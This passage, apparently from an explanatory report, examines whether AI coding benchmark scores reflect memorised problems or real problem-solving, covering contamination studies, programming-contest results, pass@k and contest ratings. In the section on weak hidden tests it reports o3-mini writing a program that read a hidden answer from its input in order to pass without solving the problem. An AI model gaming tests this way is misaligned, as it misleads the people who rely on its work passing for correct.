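| 1200–1600 | 43.7% | 0% | 69.0% | 3.1% |
| 1700–2400 | 11.4% | 0% | 21.2% | 0.9% |

Codeforces rates each problem by how contestants did on it, so comparing problems with similar ratings helps rule out a change in difficulty. Contestants may have improved over the years, which would make newer problems harder than older ones with the same rating, but that would lower a model's scores gradually rather than suddenly at its training cutoff.

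Huang and colleagues conclude that the fall in scores casts doubt on GPT-4's reasoning ability. It certainly shows that the scores on older problems were a bad guide to that ability. The scores on newer problems are a better guide, and they were low. In 2023, GPT-4 solved roughly one in eight new easy contest problems. Over the whole period, about 70% of its errors were wrong answers on the first test case, which is usually the example printed in the problem, so most of its failures did not come from overlooking corner cases.

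Contamination can also distort the ranking of models. On easy problems from January 2020 to September 2021, GPT-4 solved 73% and DeepSeek-Coder 23%. On easy problems from the following two years, GPT-4 solved 11.5% and DeepSeek-Coder 12.5%. The second comparison may favor DeepSeek-Coder, a later model that may have trained on some of those problems. Its score on easy problems fell from 33% to 9% for those released after March 2023.

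### Does popularity still help after the cutoff?

To look for a more specific sign of memorisation, Roberts and colleagues counted how often each Codeforces problem's name or number appeared on GitHub. If a model has memorised solutions, it should do better on problems that appear there more often, but only among problems published before its training cutoff.

For 6,738 Codeforces problems from before GPT-4's training cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub mentions was associated with 4.5% higher odds that the model's program would pass a test case. This is a small effect, enough to raise a 50% pass rate to about 51%. For 1,378 problems from after the cutoff, the estimated effect was zero, with a margin of error narrow enough to exclude the earlier figure. If the newer problems were harder, that would explain lower scores, but it would not obviously explain why popularity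 stopped mattering. The comparison is a little uneven because newer problems had had less time to collect mentions.

The researchers also used Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles whose answers are usually a single number. They asked the models for only the number, not a program, which makes a memorized answer especially useful. For problems released before the cutoff, the same increase in GitHub mentions was associated with 48% higher odds of a correct answer from GPT-4. GPT-4 got none of the 73 problems released after the cutoff right, so there is no way to tell whether popularity still mattered.

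Among Codeforces problems published after its training cutoff, GPT-4 still did better on the easier ones, as people do. Roberts and colleagues take this as a sign that memorization did not account for everything the models could do.

### LeetCode problems in particular

LiveCodeBench, by Jain and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence about interview problems. A DeepSeek model's scores fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, the month before the model's release. The base version, which had only been pre-trained, scored about 60% on problems from May and about 0% on those from September. GPT-4o's scores also dropped around its training-data cutoff, in the autumn of 2023. Mistral's Codestral solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

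Two months of LeetCode contests supply only about 40 problems, so chance can move a score by about 15 points in either direction. A drop from 60% to zero is far outside that range. Codestral's eight-point drop is weaker evidence of contamination because chance could explain it.

The same models' scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady. This fits the idea that LeetCode solutions are more common in training data. LeetCode's contests might instead have become harder in late 2023, but then every model should have done worse at about the same time. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large showed no significant change. (For Claude 3 Sonnet, the paper reports a sharp drop in one place and no significant change in another.)

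Comparing results across programming languages is another way to check for contamination. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o in four languages on programming tasks with known release dates. Its success rate in Java was 52.0% on tasks from before the training cutoff and 32.8% on later ones, and its rate in Scala fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which have much less code to train on, the rate stayed low and stable. If the later tasks were harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages, but the OCaml and Haskell scores were already low and had little room to fall.

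### GPT-4 and the 100 new LeetCode problems

The most widely quoted LeetCode result for GPT-4 comes from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft. They tested the model on 100 problems posted after 8 October 2022, later than its pre-training data. GPT-4 solved 38% of them with one attempt each, about the same as human LeetCode users. It did slightly worse than the users on easy problems (68% vs. 72%) and slightly better on medium (40% vs. 38%) and hard ones (11% vs. 7%).

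Readers soon objected that a problem may be older than its posting date on LeetCode. The site collects questions that are already in use, and users have a good chance of getting one added if they report on its discussion board that a large company asked it in an interview. A question posted in November 2022 may therefore have been circulating for years, and GPT-4 could have trained on a version of it.

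GPT-4's failures on Codeforces seem to support the objection, but the difficulty of the problems could also explain them. The model solved none of the ten recent easy Codeforces problems that Horace He tried, but more than two thirds of the new easy ones from LeetCode. One explanation is that LeetCode's problems were less original, since Codeforces authors write original problems for each contest. Jain and colleagues also found Codeforces problems considerably harder than LeetCode's, and "easy" means different things on the two sites.

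The LiveCodeBench results count against the strongest version of the objection, that most new LeetCode problems were old questions models had already seen. If that were true, the DeepSeek model's score would not have fallen almost to zero on problems from September 2023. The contest problems, at least, seem to have been mostly new to it. Microsoft's 100 questions still quite likely include a few recycled ones, and each would account for one percentage point of the score.

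### Rewording the problems removes the drop

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, raised a more basic doubt about the time-split test. They took 400 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to March 2024 and had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite the statements so that the same algorithmic solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the later problems in their original form, but they showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions.

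The drop may have reflected a shallow kind of contamination, in which the models had linked solutions to the exact wording of the older problems and rewording broke the link. If so, rewording should lower scores on older problems and leave scores on newer ones roughly unchanged.

Alternatively, the drop may have come more from how the newer problems were written. A model that rewrites 400 statements might make them more alike and clear up confusing ones, which would raise scores on the newer problems. A flat line over time fits both explanations, but comparing each problem's score before and after rewording would help to separate them.

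Zhang and colleagues give o4-mini's cutoff as June 2024, so it may have trained on all 400 problems and their solutions. Its rewritten versions could therefore contain hints that the originals lacked.

Their other experiments support the first explanation. They had o4-mini write 1,643 questions based on dated research papers in mathematics and physics, each requiring several steps of reasoning, and gave them to eight models. On average, the models scored 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The researchers also asked models to fill in missing words in the papers' abstracts and had a language model judge the answers. On this task, most models did worse on the later papers, with gaps of 3.5 to 5.3 points for three older models and 0.7 to 2.3 points for three newer ones.

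They then took OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and picked 40 papers it had definitely trained on. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's response. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions and was always in the top three, but it ranked first for only 17.5% of the reasoning questions. So a model that has trained on a question's source document may still not draw on it easily. Forty papers is a small sample, and influence estimates are approximate.

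Zhang and colleagues caution that contamination is possible even when scores don't drop. Yang and colleagues' result supports this caution, since training on reworded items raised scores on the originals. The two findings can be reconciled if a model learns more from concentrated training on test items than from a single pass over them in an enormous collection of text.

### Other reasons for scores to change with time

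Newer problems may simply be harder. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, tested models on programs taken from LeetCode solutions. Given a record of the steps a program had taken, the models had to find an input that would make it repeat exactly those steps, rather than solve the original puzzles.

OpenAI's o3-mini, whose cutoff was October 2023, succeeded on 52.8% of the cases from before that date and 46.9% of those from after it. On its own, this drop would usually be taken as a sign of contamination, but o4-mini, whose training data covered the whole period, fell further, from 67.6% to 51.6%. Two other models, which according to Wang and colleagues also had later cutoffs, fell by similar proportions to o3-mini. The researchers attribute the drops to the length of the tasks, which averaged 220 program steps before October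 2023 and 289 after it.

Scores can also rise after the cutoff. Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024), in *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, collected almost 2.5 million dated Python functions, sampled 384 from each year between 2018 and 2023, and asked code models to complete them. The models sometimes did better on functions written after their cutoffs. Cao and colleagues warn that programmers now write code with AI assistants, so recent code may resemble what the models produce. Completing everyday functions differs from solving puzzles, but the result shows that newer material isn't automatically harder for a model.

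Zhang and Stadie (2026) make a more general criticism in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, a study of models that forecast events. They tested five leading models only on questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after the model's training cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, a pattern that normally suggests a leak. This is probably because a model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff, and its knowledge gradually goes out of date.

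They also prove that no one can work out the size of a leak from scores and dates alone. Suppose a model gets 70% on problems published before its training cutoff and 50% on later ones. The 20-point gap could come from memorised answers, legitimate causes or any mixture of the two. A model that gets 60% on both sets could still have benefited from a leak, since it might have scored 50% on the older problems without one.

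This problem is probably less severe for coding puzzles than for forecasts. A forecaster needs recent news, but coding techniques such as the sliding window work as well today as they did ten years ago. However, the popular types of problems and their difficulty do change over time.

Zhang and Stadie offer two remedies, both of which use information beyond the scores. The first looks for a jump in scores exactly at the cutoff, because ability should change gradually across question dates, while any help from memorized questions ends abruptly. The second compares the model with a similar one that has seen none of the questions, to measure how much scores change for other reasons. When they tested leading models, they found a leak at the cutoff in one. They found no significant leak at the tested dates in five others that had done better on older questions.

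By these standards, the evidence on GPT-4 and Codeforces is strong. The drop was very large and came within about a week, and the link with GitHub disappeared. The DeepSeek model's drop on LeetCode problems is also convincing because it was so large and other models did not share it. A drop of a few points from one year's problems to the next, with no other model for comparison, is weak evidence.

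### Newer models

The sharp drops were all in models from 2023 and 2024. For more recent models, the closest result is from *InteractBench* (2026), a collection of contest problems in which the program does not receive all the information at the start. *InteractBench* tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and calculated each one's average score on all problems from a given year onwards. As the starting year moved forward, the averages changed gradually, without a sharp drop.

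That is mildly reassuring, but this way of averaging makes a sudden drop harder to see. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems from each of the years 2021 to 2024, which it has seen, and 40% of those from 2025, which it hasn't. With equal numbers of problems in each year, the averages are 72%, 70%, 67%, 60% and 40%. The final drop is 20 points instead of 40 because the 2025 problems also lower the earlier averages. The split is also by calendar year rather than at each model's cutoff.

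There appear to be no comparable results for the leading models of late 2026 on LeetCode problems, and such results would be difficult to produce. LeetCode added about 350 problems a year at its 2025 rate, so a tester who waited three months after a model's training cutoff would have fewer than 90 new ones. If the model solved 90% of them, the margin of error would be about plus or minus six percentage points, enough to hide a modest effect of contamination. A model that solved nearly all the old and new problems would also show no drop in score, even if it had memorized the solutions to the old ones.

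## Scores on problems written after training

A live programming contest uses problems that nobody outside the organising team has seen. Before it starts, no solutions or forum discussions are online for a model to train on. The hardest contests also set much harder problems than LeetCode does, so they can still distinguish between systems that solve nearly every interview puzzle.

AI systems have beaten the best human contestants at several programming contests whose problems were written after the systems were trained. The systems could not have seen these problems in training, but their scores also depend on how many programs they may submit, how good the hidden tests are and how much computing power they use.

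### The informatics olympiad

In the 2024 IOI, OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. It had the same limits as the student contestants, with ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem. The IOI divides each problem into subtasks worth separate points and counts a contestant's best result on each.

Engineers designed a procedure to make the most of the 50 submissions, which OpenAI describes in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*:

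1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also wrote random test inputs, and the system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
3. The system scored each group, partly by how its programs did on the public examples and the generated tests.
4. It submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtasks, and lowered a group's score each time it used one of its programs.

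OpenAI later compared the live result with other ways of choosing submissions, and with its next model, o3.

| System | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50, chosen at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50, chosen by the procedure (live result) | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | 395.64 |

o1-ioi's live score put it at the 49th percentile. The system had written programs good enough for a gold medal, which required about 360 points, but could not reliably pick them out.

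The o3 result was not live, but the model's training cutoff came before the contest, and OpenAI searched the training data for the problems and found no contamination. Instead of the elaborate procedure, the researchers simply took 1,024 attempts at each problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had done the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to check a fast program by writing a slow but simple one and comparing their answers. For the sliding-window puzzle, that would mean checking the nine-line solution against a program that tries every stretch.

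OpenAI concludes that general training made the hand-engineered strategy unnecessary. The scores support that, but o3 also had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, so the comparison does not show whether that strategy would have raised o3's score further.

Results at the IOI have since improved quickly. In 2025, an OpenAI system ranked sixth against 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA system scored 535.4 points in 2026, against 498.27 for the best human.

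### The ICPC World Finals

At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, with credit only for complete solutions. OpenAI's system solved all 12, the best university team solved 11, and Google DeepMind's system solved 10.

According to OpenAI researchers' statements, collected by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Its first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. The models could run their code but had no internet access. OpenAI said that it had not trained any of them specifically for the ICPC.

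Lin and Cheng (2025) explain in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Google used an advanced version of its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model, which competed remotely and started ten minutes after the students. It solved ten problems, which would have placed it second among the university teams. Within half an hour, it had solved one that no team solved.

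The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and correct but did not examine the system that produced them, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how it worked. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that it received the same problem file and time limit as the students and sent its programs to an official judge. A commenter on jonathanirvings's Codeforces blog was suspicious of a statement that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". Extra resources would make the comparison with students less fair, but they would not have shown the system the problems in advance.

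### AtCoder's finals

AtCoder holds finals in two divisions. Contestants in the algorithm division look for exact and efficient solutions, much as they do at the ICPC. Those in the heuristic division get one open-ended optimisation problem, such as planning delivery routes, and try to find the best answer they can in the time allowed.

OpenAI's model came second in the ten-hour heuristic final in 2025. The winner, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, beat it by about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. An agent from Sakana AI later won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people. The company says its agent, which used several leading models, found a better algorithm than the one the problem setters had intended.

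In July 2026 OpenAI won both divisions of the finals, which it sponsored. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they expected to favour people. Even so, Dębiak guessed people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

The algorithm final had five problems worth 8,300 points in total. OpenAI's system solved all of them in the seven hours, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. Two of the problems were not solved by any human. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it to use more computing. It had no internet access. Minaiev added that OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

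### Old and new LeetCode problems

All of these contests are much harder than coding interviews. The programmer Alex Svetkin has run a series of small tests on interview problems, in which each model gets one attempt per problem and LeetCode's judge marks the result.

The 2024 test, HackerNoon's *Testing LLMs on Solving Leetcode Problems*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two Gemini models 236 well-known problems and the 240 most recent ones. The models did decently on the well-known problems and much worse on the new ones. Claude solved one of the new hard problems, and the other models solved none.

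A year later, *Testing LLMs on Solving Leetcode Problems in 2025* (Svetkin, 2025) found that models still did worse on new problems than on well-known ones, but that some "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could now solve a sizeable share of the new medium and hard problems. The gap is hard to interpret because the new problems were also more difficult. A third of them were rated hard, compared with about a tenth of the well-known ones, and LeetCode users' submissions succeeded less often on them (37% against 53%). Svetkin also left most of the reasoning models out of the test on well-known problems, considering the results predictable.

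The third test, HackerNoon's *Comparing LLMs' Coding Abilities Across Programming Languages*, included GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The model solved 93% of 100 problems published between October 2025 and February 2026, only 15 of which were easy. Svetkin did not test older problems this time, but the model could have scored at most seven points higher on them. Some of the new problems may have been recycled, as LeetCode problems sometimes are, but a few recycled problems could not account for a score of 93%.

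That score was for programs in Python. GPT-5 mini solved only 63% of the same problems when it had to write in Elixir, a much less common language. The algorithms hardly change from one language to another, so the 30-point difference probably has more to do with the model's skill in Elixir than with its problem-solving ability.

### How repeated attempts raise a score

Svetkin allowed one attempt per problem, but many published scores allow more. Testers usually report these as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is accepted. To estimate it, they have the model write n programs for a problem, count the number c that pass, and calculate:

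pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of selections of k programs that contain only failures.

Suppose a model writes ten programs and two of them pass. Pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 56 of them leave out both working programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The score for the same ten programs therefore depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

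A simpler method treats 20% as the model's true chance of success and calculates 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But the true chance is uncertain after only ten attempts, and over many problems this method underestimates on average.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the model's k programs passes the hidden tests, so a high score does not show that the model can identify which of its programs work. This doesn't matter to a user who has a reliable automatic check and can run attempts until one passes. A user without one might get ten programs, eight of them wrong, and have to work out which to trust. OpenAI's o1-ioi had the same difficulty choosing among its programs at the IOI.

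Contests vary in how they treat wrong attempts. The IOI does not penalise them within its limit of 50 submissions. At the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final, each wrong attempt added five minutes to a contestant's time, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, but time only broke ties on points. OpenAI's system could therefore fail several times on a problem without endangering its lead.

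In *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached medal-level scores on past IOI contests although their pass@1 was fairly low. The scoring rules help explain this difference, because a contestant can win an IOI medal by collecting points for subtasks without completely solving many problems, whereas pass@1 normally counts only complete solutions on the first try.

### What a rating means

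A contest rating accounts for problem difficulty. On Codeforces, a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own, and a lower chance of solving one rated higher. A player rated d points below an opponent can expect to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of their games.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used recent contest problems to rate OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting. With one attempt per problem, the model's rating was 1793, roughly in the top 5% of human contestants. With ten attempts, it was 2334, well inside the top 2%. The model's two ratings differ by 541 points, and a player rated that far below an opponent would be expected to win about 4% of their games (1/(1 + 10^(541/400))).

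Extra attempts helped only where the model had some chance of success. For example, a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt becomes nearly 10% over ten independent attempts. In this study, o4-mini solved none of the hardest problems, however many attempts it had. By July 2026, OpenAI's system was solving problems that none of the human finalists at AtCoder had solved.

OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini when it could make several attempts and run its code. Zheng and colleagues suspect that running code explains most of the remaining difference, though they did not test this directly. Selecting among attempts also raises ratings. On Codeforces, o1-ioi's rating rose from 1807 to 2092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the public examples, and to 2214 with the full selection procedure.

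Speed can also inflate a rating, because Codeforces rewards contestants who finish early and a model types almost instantly. Zheng and colleagues estimate that this advantage adds 200 to 300 points in ratings that assume unlimited typing speed. A contestant with a 250-point advantage over an otherwise equal opponent would win about 81% of the time, instead of half. They excluded this advantage by considering only whether the model solved each problem.

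Models' ratings also fell sharply in the latest contests. On its high reasoning setting, o4-mini dropped from above 2300 to around 1900. The problem setters may have started choosing tasks that are hard for models, to stop contestants from cheating with AI. Such a fall could easily be mistaken for a sign of contamination.

### When the hidden tests are weak

A program that passes every hidden test may still be wrong, as Li and colleagues found when they built AlphaCode. In 2023 the EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval's tests about 80-fold and caught many wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. In 2025 Zheng and colleagues wrote that LiveCodeBench's tests were also vulnerable to false positives.

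Weak tests matter more when a model gets several attempts at a problem. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but the tests accept 5% of its wrong programs. Its chance of undeserved credit is 5% with one attempt and about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) with ten independent attempts.

The big contests check solutions more thoroughly than most research datasets do. Before a Codeforces round, experienced testers write programs that are subtly wrong or too slow, and the problem setters improve the tests until all of these programs fail. Contestants can then "hack" each other's solutions by finding an input that breaks them, and Codeforces adds every successful input to the final tests.

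Models sometimes try to pass the tests without solving the problem. Zheng and colleagues gave o3-mini a problem from a 2025 ICPC championship in which the program has to find a hidden formula by making queries. One of the model's programs first checked whether the formula was already in its input, as it is in a special mode for testing other people's solutions, and printed it if so. This would fail on the official judge, which does not supply the formula, but it might succeed on a carelessly assembled copy of the tests.

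In AtCoder's heuristic contests, a contestant might tune a program to the particular inputs used for scoring. The *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* allowed a new submission every five minutes without penalty, but the final ranking used new inputs and only the last valid submission. Tuning a program to the earlier inputs therefore helped only if the improvement carried over to the new ones.

### Unequal resources

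People and AI systems have different resources even when they compete under the same rules. No IOI contestant could write 10,000 programs for one subtask. At the ICPC, three students share a computer, while Google had several Gemini agents propose solutions, run them and improve them using all the agents' attempts. Google's announcement does not include the amount of computing the agents used.

Some tests put the model at a disadvantage instead. In the main LiveCodeBench Pro test, models had to submit programs without running them first, whereas human contestants can always run theirs. The researchers examined 125 rejected programs from o3-mini and 125 from people with similar ratings. The model's programs failed on the examples printed in the problem 45 more times than the human programs did, and a trial run would have exposed many of those mistakes.

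A machine that finds a correct solution after thousands of attempts has still solved the problem, so this inequality doesn't matter if the question is only whether machines can solve new contest problems. It does matter a great deal to a claim that the machine is a better problem-solver than a person. There is no obvious way to convert computing into human effort, though publishing the cost of each solution would help. Zheng and colleagues did this for single attempts, which cost about ten cents per problem for o4-mini at its high setting.

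### New problems, familiar methods

A system that solves an unpublished problem without internet access cannot be recalling its solution, unless the problem leaked or the organisers unknowingly reused an old one. Either could happen occasionally, but neither plausibly explains solving all 12 problems at the ICPC or repeatedly winning other contests. These results show that models can do more than repeat answers from their training data.

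High scores on problems written after training may still depend heavily on familiarity with similar problems. The ICPC problem that only the AI systems solved was to configure a network of ducts so that liquid fills a group of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value, used a theorem from game theory to turn the task into a search for the right values, and found them with standard search and optimisation techniques. Choosing and combining known methods for a new problem is much of what people mean by problem-solving, but the training data of a model trained on thousands of contest problems may have included similar combinations. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues found that models did worst on problems that require a new observation, which suggests that familiarity mattered at least then.

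A system tested on new problems may still have been trained specifically for contests. OpenAI gave o1-ioi extra training on programming problems, and Lin and Cheng say that Google trained Gemini on some of the hardest coding problems available. Such preparation is fair, but it makes it harder to infer how well the systems would do at other tasks. Lin and Cheng write that the ICPC requires the same skills as designing drugs or microchips, but their announcement includes no results from either field.

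## Recognising a familiar type of problem versus working out a new one

A new problem can still belong to a well-known type. Even if contest organisers keep a problem secret until the start, a contestant may have practised on a hundred similar ones. A solver might remember the solution to the problem, recognise which standard method it needs, or have to devise a method. The finished program can look the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, a tester has to change the problem and see whether the solver still succeeds.

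| How the solver gets the answer | Changes it should survive | Changes that should defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a solution | Trivial ones, such as a synonym | A thorough rewording, a new story, a changed condition |
| Matching the problem to a known method | A thorough rewording, a new story | A changed condition that breaks the method |
| Devising a method | All of the above | Anything that makes the problem too hard for this solver |

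Real solvers mix these. Someone may recognise half of a problem and have to work out the rest.

### The sliding window with negative numbers

Suppose the sliding-window puzzle allows negative numbers. The statement hardly changes, and the task is still to find the longest unbroken stretch whose sum is at most k. Given the list 5, −4, 1 and a limit of 2, the standard program adds the 5, finds that it exceeds the limit and drops it, then adds −4 and 1 and returns a length of 2. But the whole list sums to 2, so the right answer is 3. Dropping the 5 would be safe if all the numbers were positive, because adding more numbers could then never bring the sum back within the limit.

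A solver who matches on wording sees "longest stretch" and "at most k" and submits the usual nine-line solution. That solution's method needs positive numbers, so a solver who checks why it works notices that it doesn't apply here and looks for another method.

One working method uses running totals, which for this list are 0, 5, 1 and 2. The sum of any stretch is a later total minus an earlier one. For each total, the program looks for the earliest previous total that is at least the current total minus k. For the final total of 2, the starting total of 0 qualifies, which gives the full length of 3. A total can be the earliest match only if it is higher than all those before it. These totals form an increasing list, so the program can find the right one by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 17 steps for an input of 100,000 numbers. Doing this for every total takes roughly 1.7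 million steps, which is still fast.

Failing the altered puzzle is more informative than passing it. Running totals and repeated halving are textbook techniques, so a solver could pass by matching the new puzzle to another familiar type. But a solver might also fail because it misread the puzzle, so a tester would want many altered puzzles.

### Changing the words but not the solution

Experimenters have more often done the opposite, changing a problem's wording but not its solution. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) gave GPT-4o 1,191 LeetCode questions, and it solved 750 (63%). They then had GPT-4o replace one, two or three keywords in each solved question with synonyms.

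| Keywords replaced | Questions still solved, out of 750 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 694 (93%) |
| 2 | 682 (91%) |
| 3 | 680 (91%) |

Jo and colleagues conclude that the model's ability comes from memorisation, not reasoning. They also find that GPT-4o did worse on medium and hard questions that were added more recently.

The synonym result is too weak to support that conclusion. GPT-4o failed 56 questions after one replacement but only 14 more after the next two, which is odd if the wording caused the failures. Selection could explain part of the pattern. A language model can pass a problem on one run and fail it on the next, and these 750 questions were chosen because GPT-4o had just passed them. If it had a 93% chance of passing each one on any given run, it would have scored about 93% with no words changed. A second run of the original questions would show how much of the drop was due to the synonyms.

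Some synonyms may also have changed a question's meaning, since programming questions are full of technical terms. Jo and colleagues checked this by choosing synonyms by hand for 25 questions, and got similar results.

The 93% does not show that the model was reasoning either, because a person who had memorised a solution would still recognise the question with one word changed. *Test of Time* used a harsher test of the same kind by rewriting whole questions. Jo and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and doubted that working step by step would make much difference on LeetCode, but reasoning models have since done far better on new LeetCode problems than earlier models did.

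Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tried to measure how suddenly a model fails as the text of a problem changes. They tested eight openly available code models on 19 benchmarks, in four steps:

1. Make several versions of each input, each a little more disturbed than the last but with changes small enough that a person would ignore them.
2. Collect several answers from the model to each version.
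3. Average the model's performance on each version.
4. Take the largest fall between one version and the next as the score.

The score is the largest drop between consecutive results, so performance of 0.90, 0.85, 0.25 and 0.20 gives a score of 0.60. It is based on the idea that performance falls abruptly on memorised material and gradually on other material. In one illustration, GPT-4o completed a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC text. Small disturbances caused its performance to collapse suddenly on the poem but decline slowly on the news text.

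StarCoder scored as high as 0.8 on some benchmarks, including the APPS collection of coding problems, while QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most. StarCoder's training data included APPS, so a high score there is expected. Scores were unexpectedly low on two collections that many researchers suspect have leaked. They were between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, a set of software bugs, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a set of security flaws.

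Djiré and colleagues point out that a high score can also mean the model lacks the knowledge to handle the altered versions. A low score is ambiguous too, because a model that fails the original problem has no performance to lose. Their formula compares each answer with a reference by edit distance, roughly the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, so a model that switched to a different but equally correct program could appear to have got worse. The measure is probably most useful for comparing models on the same benchmark, as with StarCoder and QwenCoder on APPS.

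Both experiments can help to detect recall. They cannot separate matching from devising, because the original method still works on every altered problem.

### Contest problems sorted by the thinking they require

Zheng and colleagues approached that harder distinction by sorting problems instead of altering them. For LiveCodeBench Pro, olympiad medallists labelled 584 contest problems by the kind of thinking each requires. The collection leaves out LeetCode, whose problems the researchers consider easier and more likely to have leaked. They also say that many LeetCode problems test quick implementation or knowledge of standard library functions more than algorithmic insight.

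A knowledge-heavy problem is much easier for someone who already knows the right technique. In one example, the solver gets two strings of 0s and 1s and must find the position in the longer string where the shorter one would match with the fewest changes. Comparing them at every position is too slow when each can have a million digits. The fast Fourier transform, a standard tool, counts the mismatches at all positions at once. A solver who knows this technique mainly has to write the code correctly. The medallists class "two pointers", the family of techniques that includes the sliding window, as knowledge-heavy.

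An observation-heavy problem becomes much simpler once the solver notices certain facts about it. In one example, Alice and Bob take turns on a row of red and blue cells. Alice paints two neighbouring cells white if at least one is red, Bob does the same if at least one is blue, and whoever cannot move loses. Alice wins if there are more red cells at the start, and Bob wins if there are more blue. If the colours are tied, only the lengths of the alternating red-and-blue runs matter, and a table of results by run length eventually repeats every 34 cells. A solver who has noticed these facts can write the program in about twenty lines.

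The medallists called a third group logic-heavy. These problems need a long, careful derivation but no flash of insight.

Zheng and colleagues also divided the problems by difficulty. Easy ones have a Codeforces rating of up to 2000, and a world-class contestant can typically solve them in about 15 minutes with textbook techniques. Medium ones, up to 3000, require the solver to combine two or more established algorithms with some mathematical reasoning. Hard ones defeat more than 99.9% of contestants. These were some of the results in mid-2025, with one attempt per problem and no tools:

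| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high reasoning setting) | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros, which attracted attention, add little information beyond the models' ratings. The best model was rated 2116. By the usual formula, a human contestant with that rating would have at most a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated above 3000 (1/(1 + 10^(884/400))). Nearly all human contestants would also score zero or close to it.

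The differences between types of problem are more revealing, because the ratings already account for difficulty. On its high setting, o4-mini performed above grandmaster level, one of the top Codeforces ranks, in combinatorics, dynamic programming (building up an answer from the answers to smaller problems) and segment trees (a standard data structure). Most models' ratings were below 1500 on game theory and other types that depend heavily on observation. Human contestants' ratings varied less between types.

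Zheng and colleagues explain that the patterns needed for knowledge-heavy problems appear word for word in the training data, whereas a new insight does not. This is plausible, and it fits the idea that the models were better at matching known patterns than at devising new solutions. However, they inferred this from the scores, since they could not inspect the training data of models such as o4-mini. *AetherCode* (2025), another collection of contest problems, offers partial support, reporting that all the models tested did well on pattern-based categories such as basic algorithms and strings.

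Longer reasoning helped more on some topics than on others. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was rated nearly 1,400 points above its ordinary V3 model in combinatorics and about 700 points above on segment trees. The improvement was among the smallest in game theory, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with reasoning than without.

Extra attempts, however, helped a lot on some observation-heavy problems. Game theory, greedy algorithms (which take the best-looking option at each step) and case work were among the five categories that improved most when o4-mini had ten attempts. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a solver can often guess the pattern in such problems without proving it. In the colouring game, a program that assumed the right repeating pattern would pass even if its author didn't know why the pattern repeats. When a solver has many attempts, passing an observation-heavy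 problem therefore doesn't reliably show that it made the observation.

### How far the scores have risen

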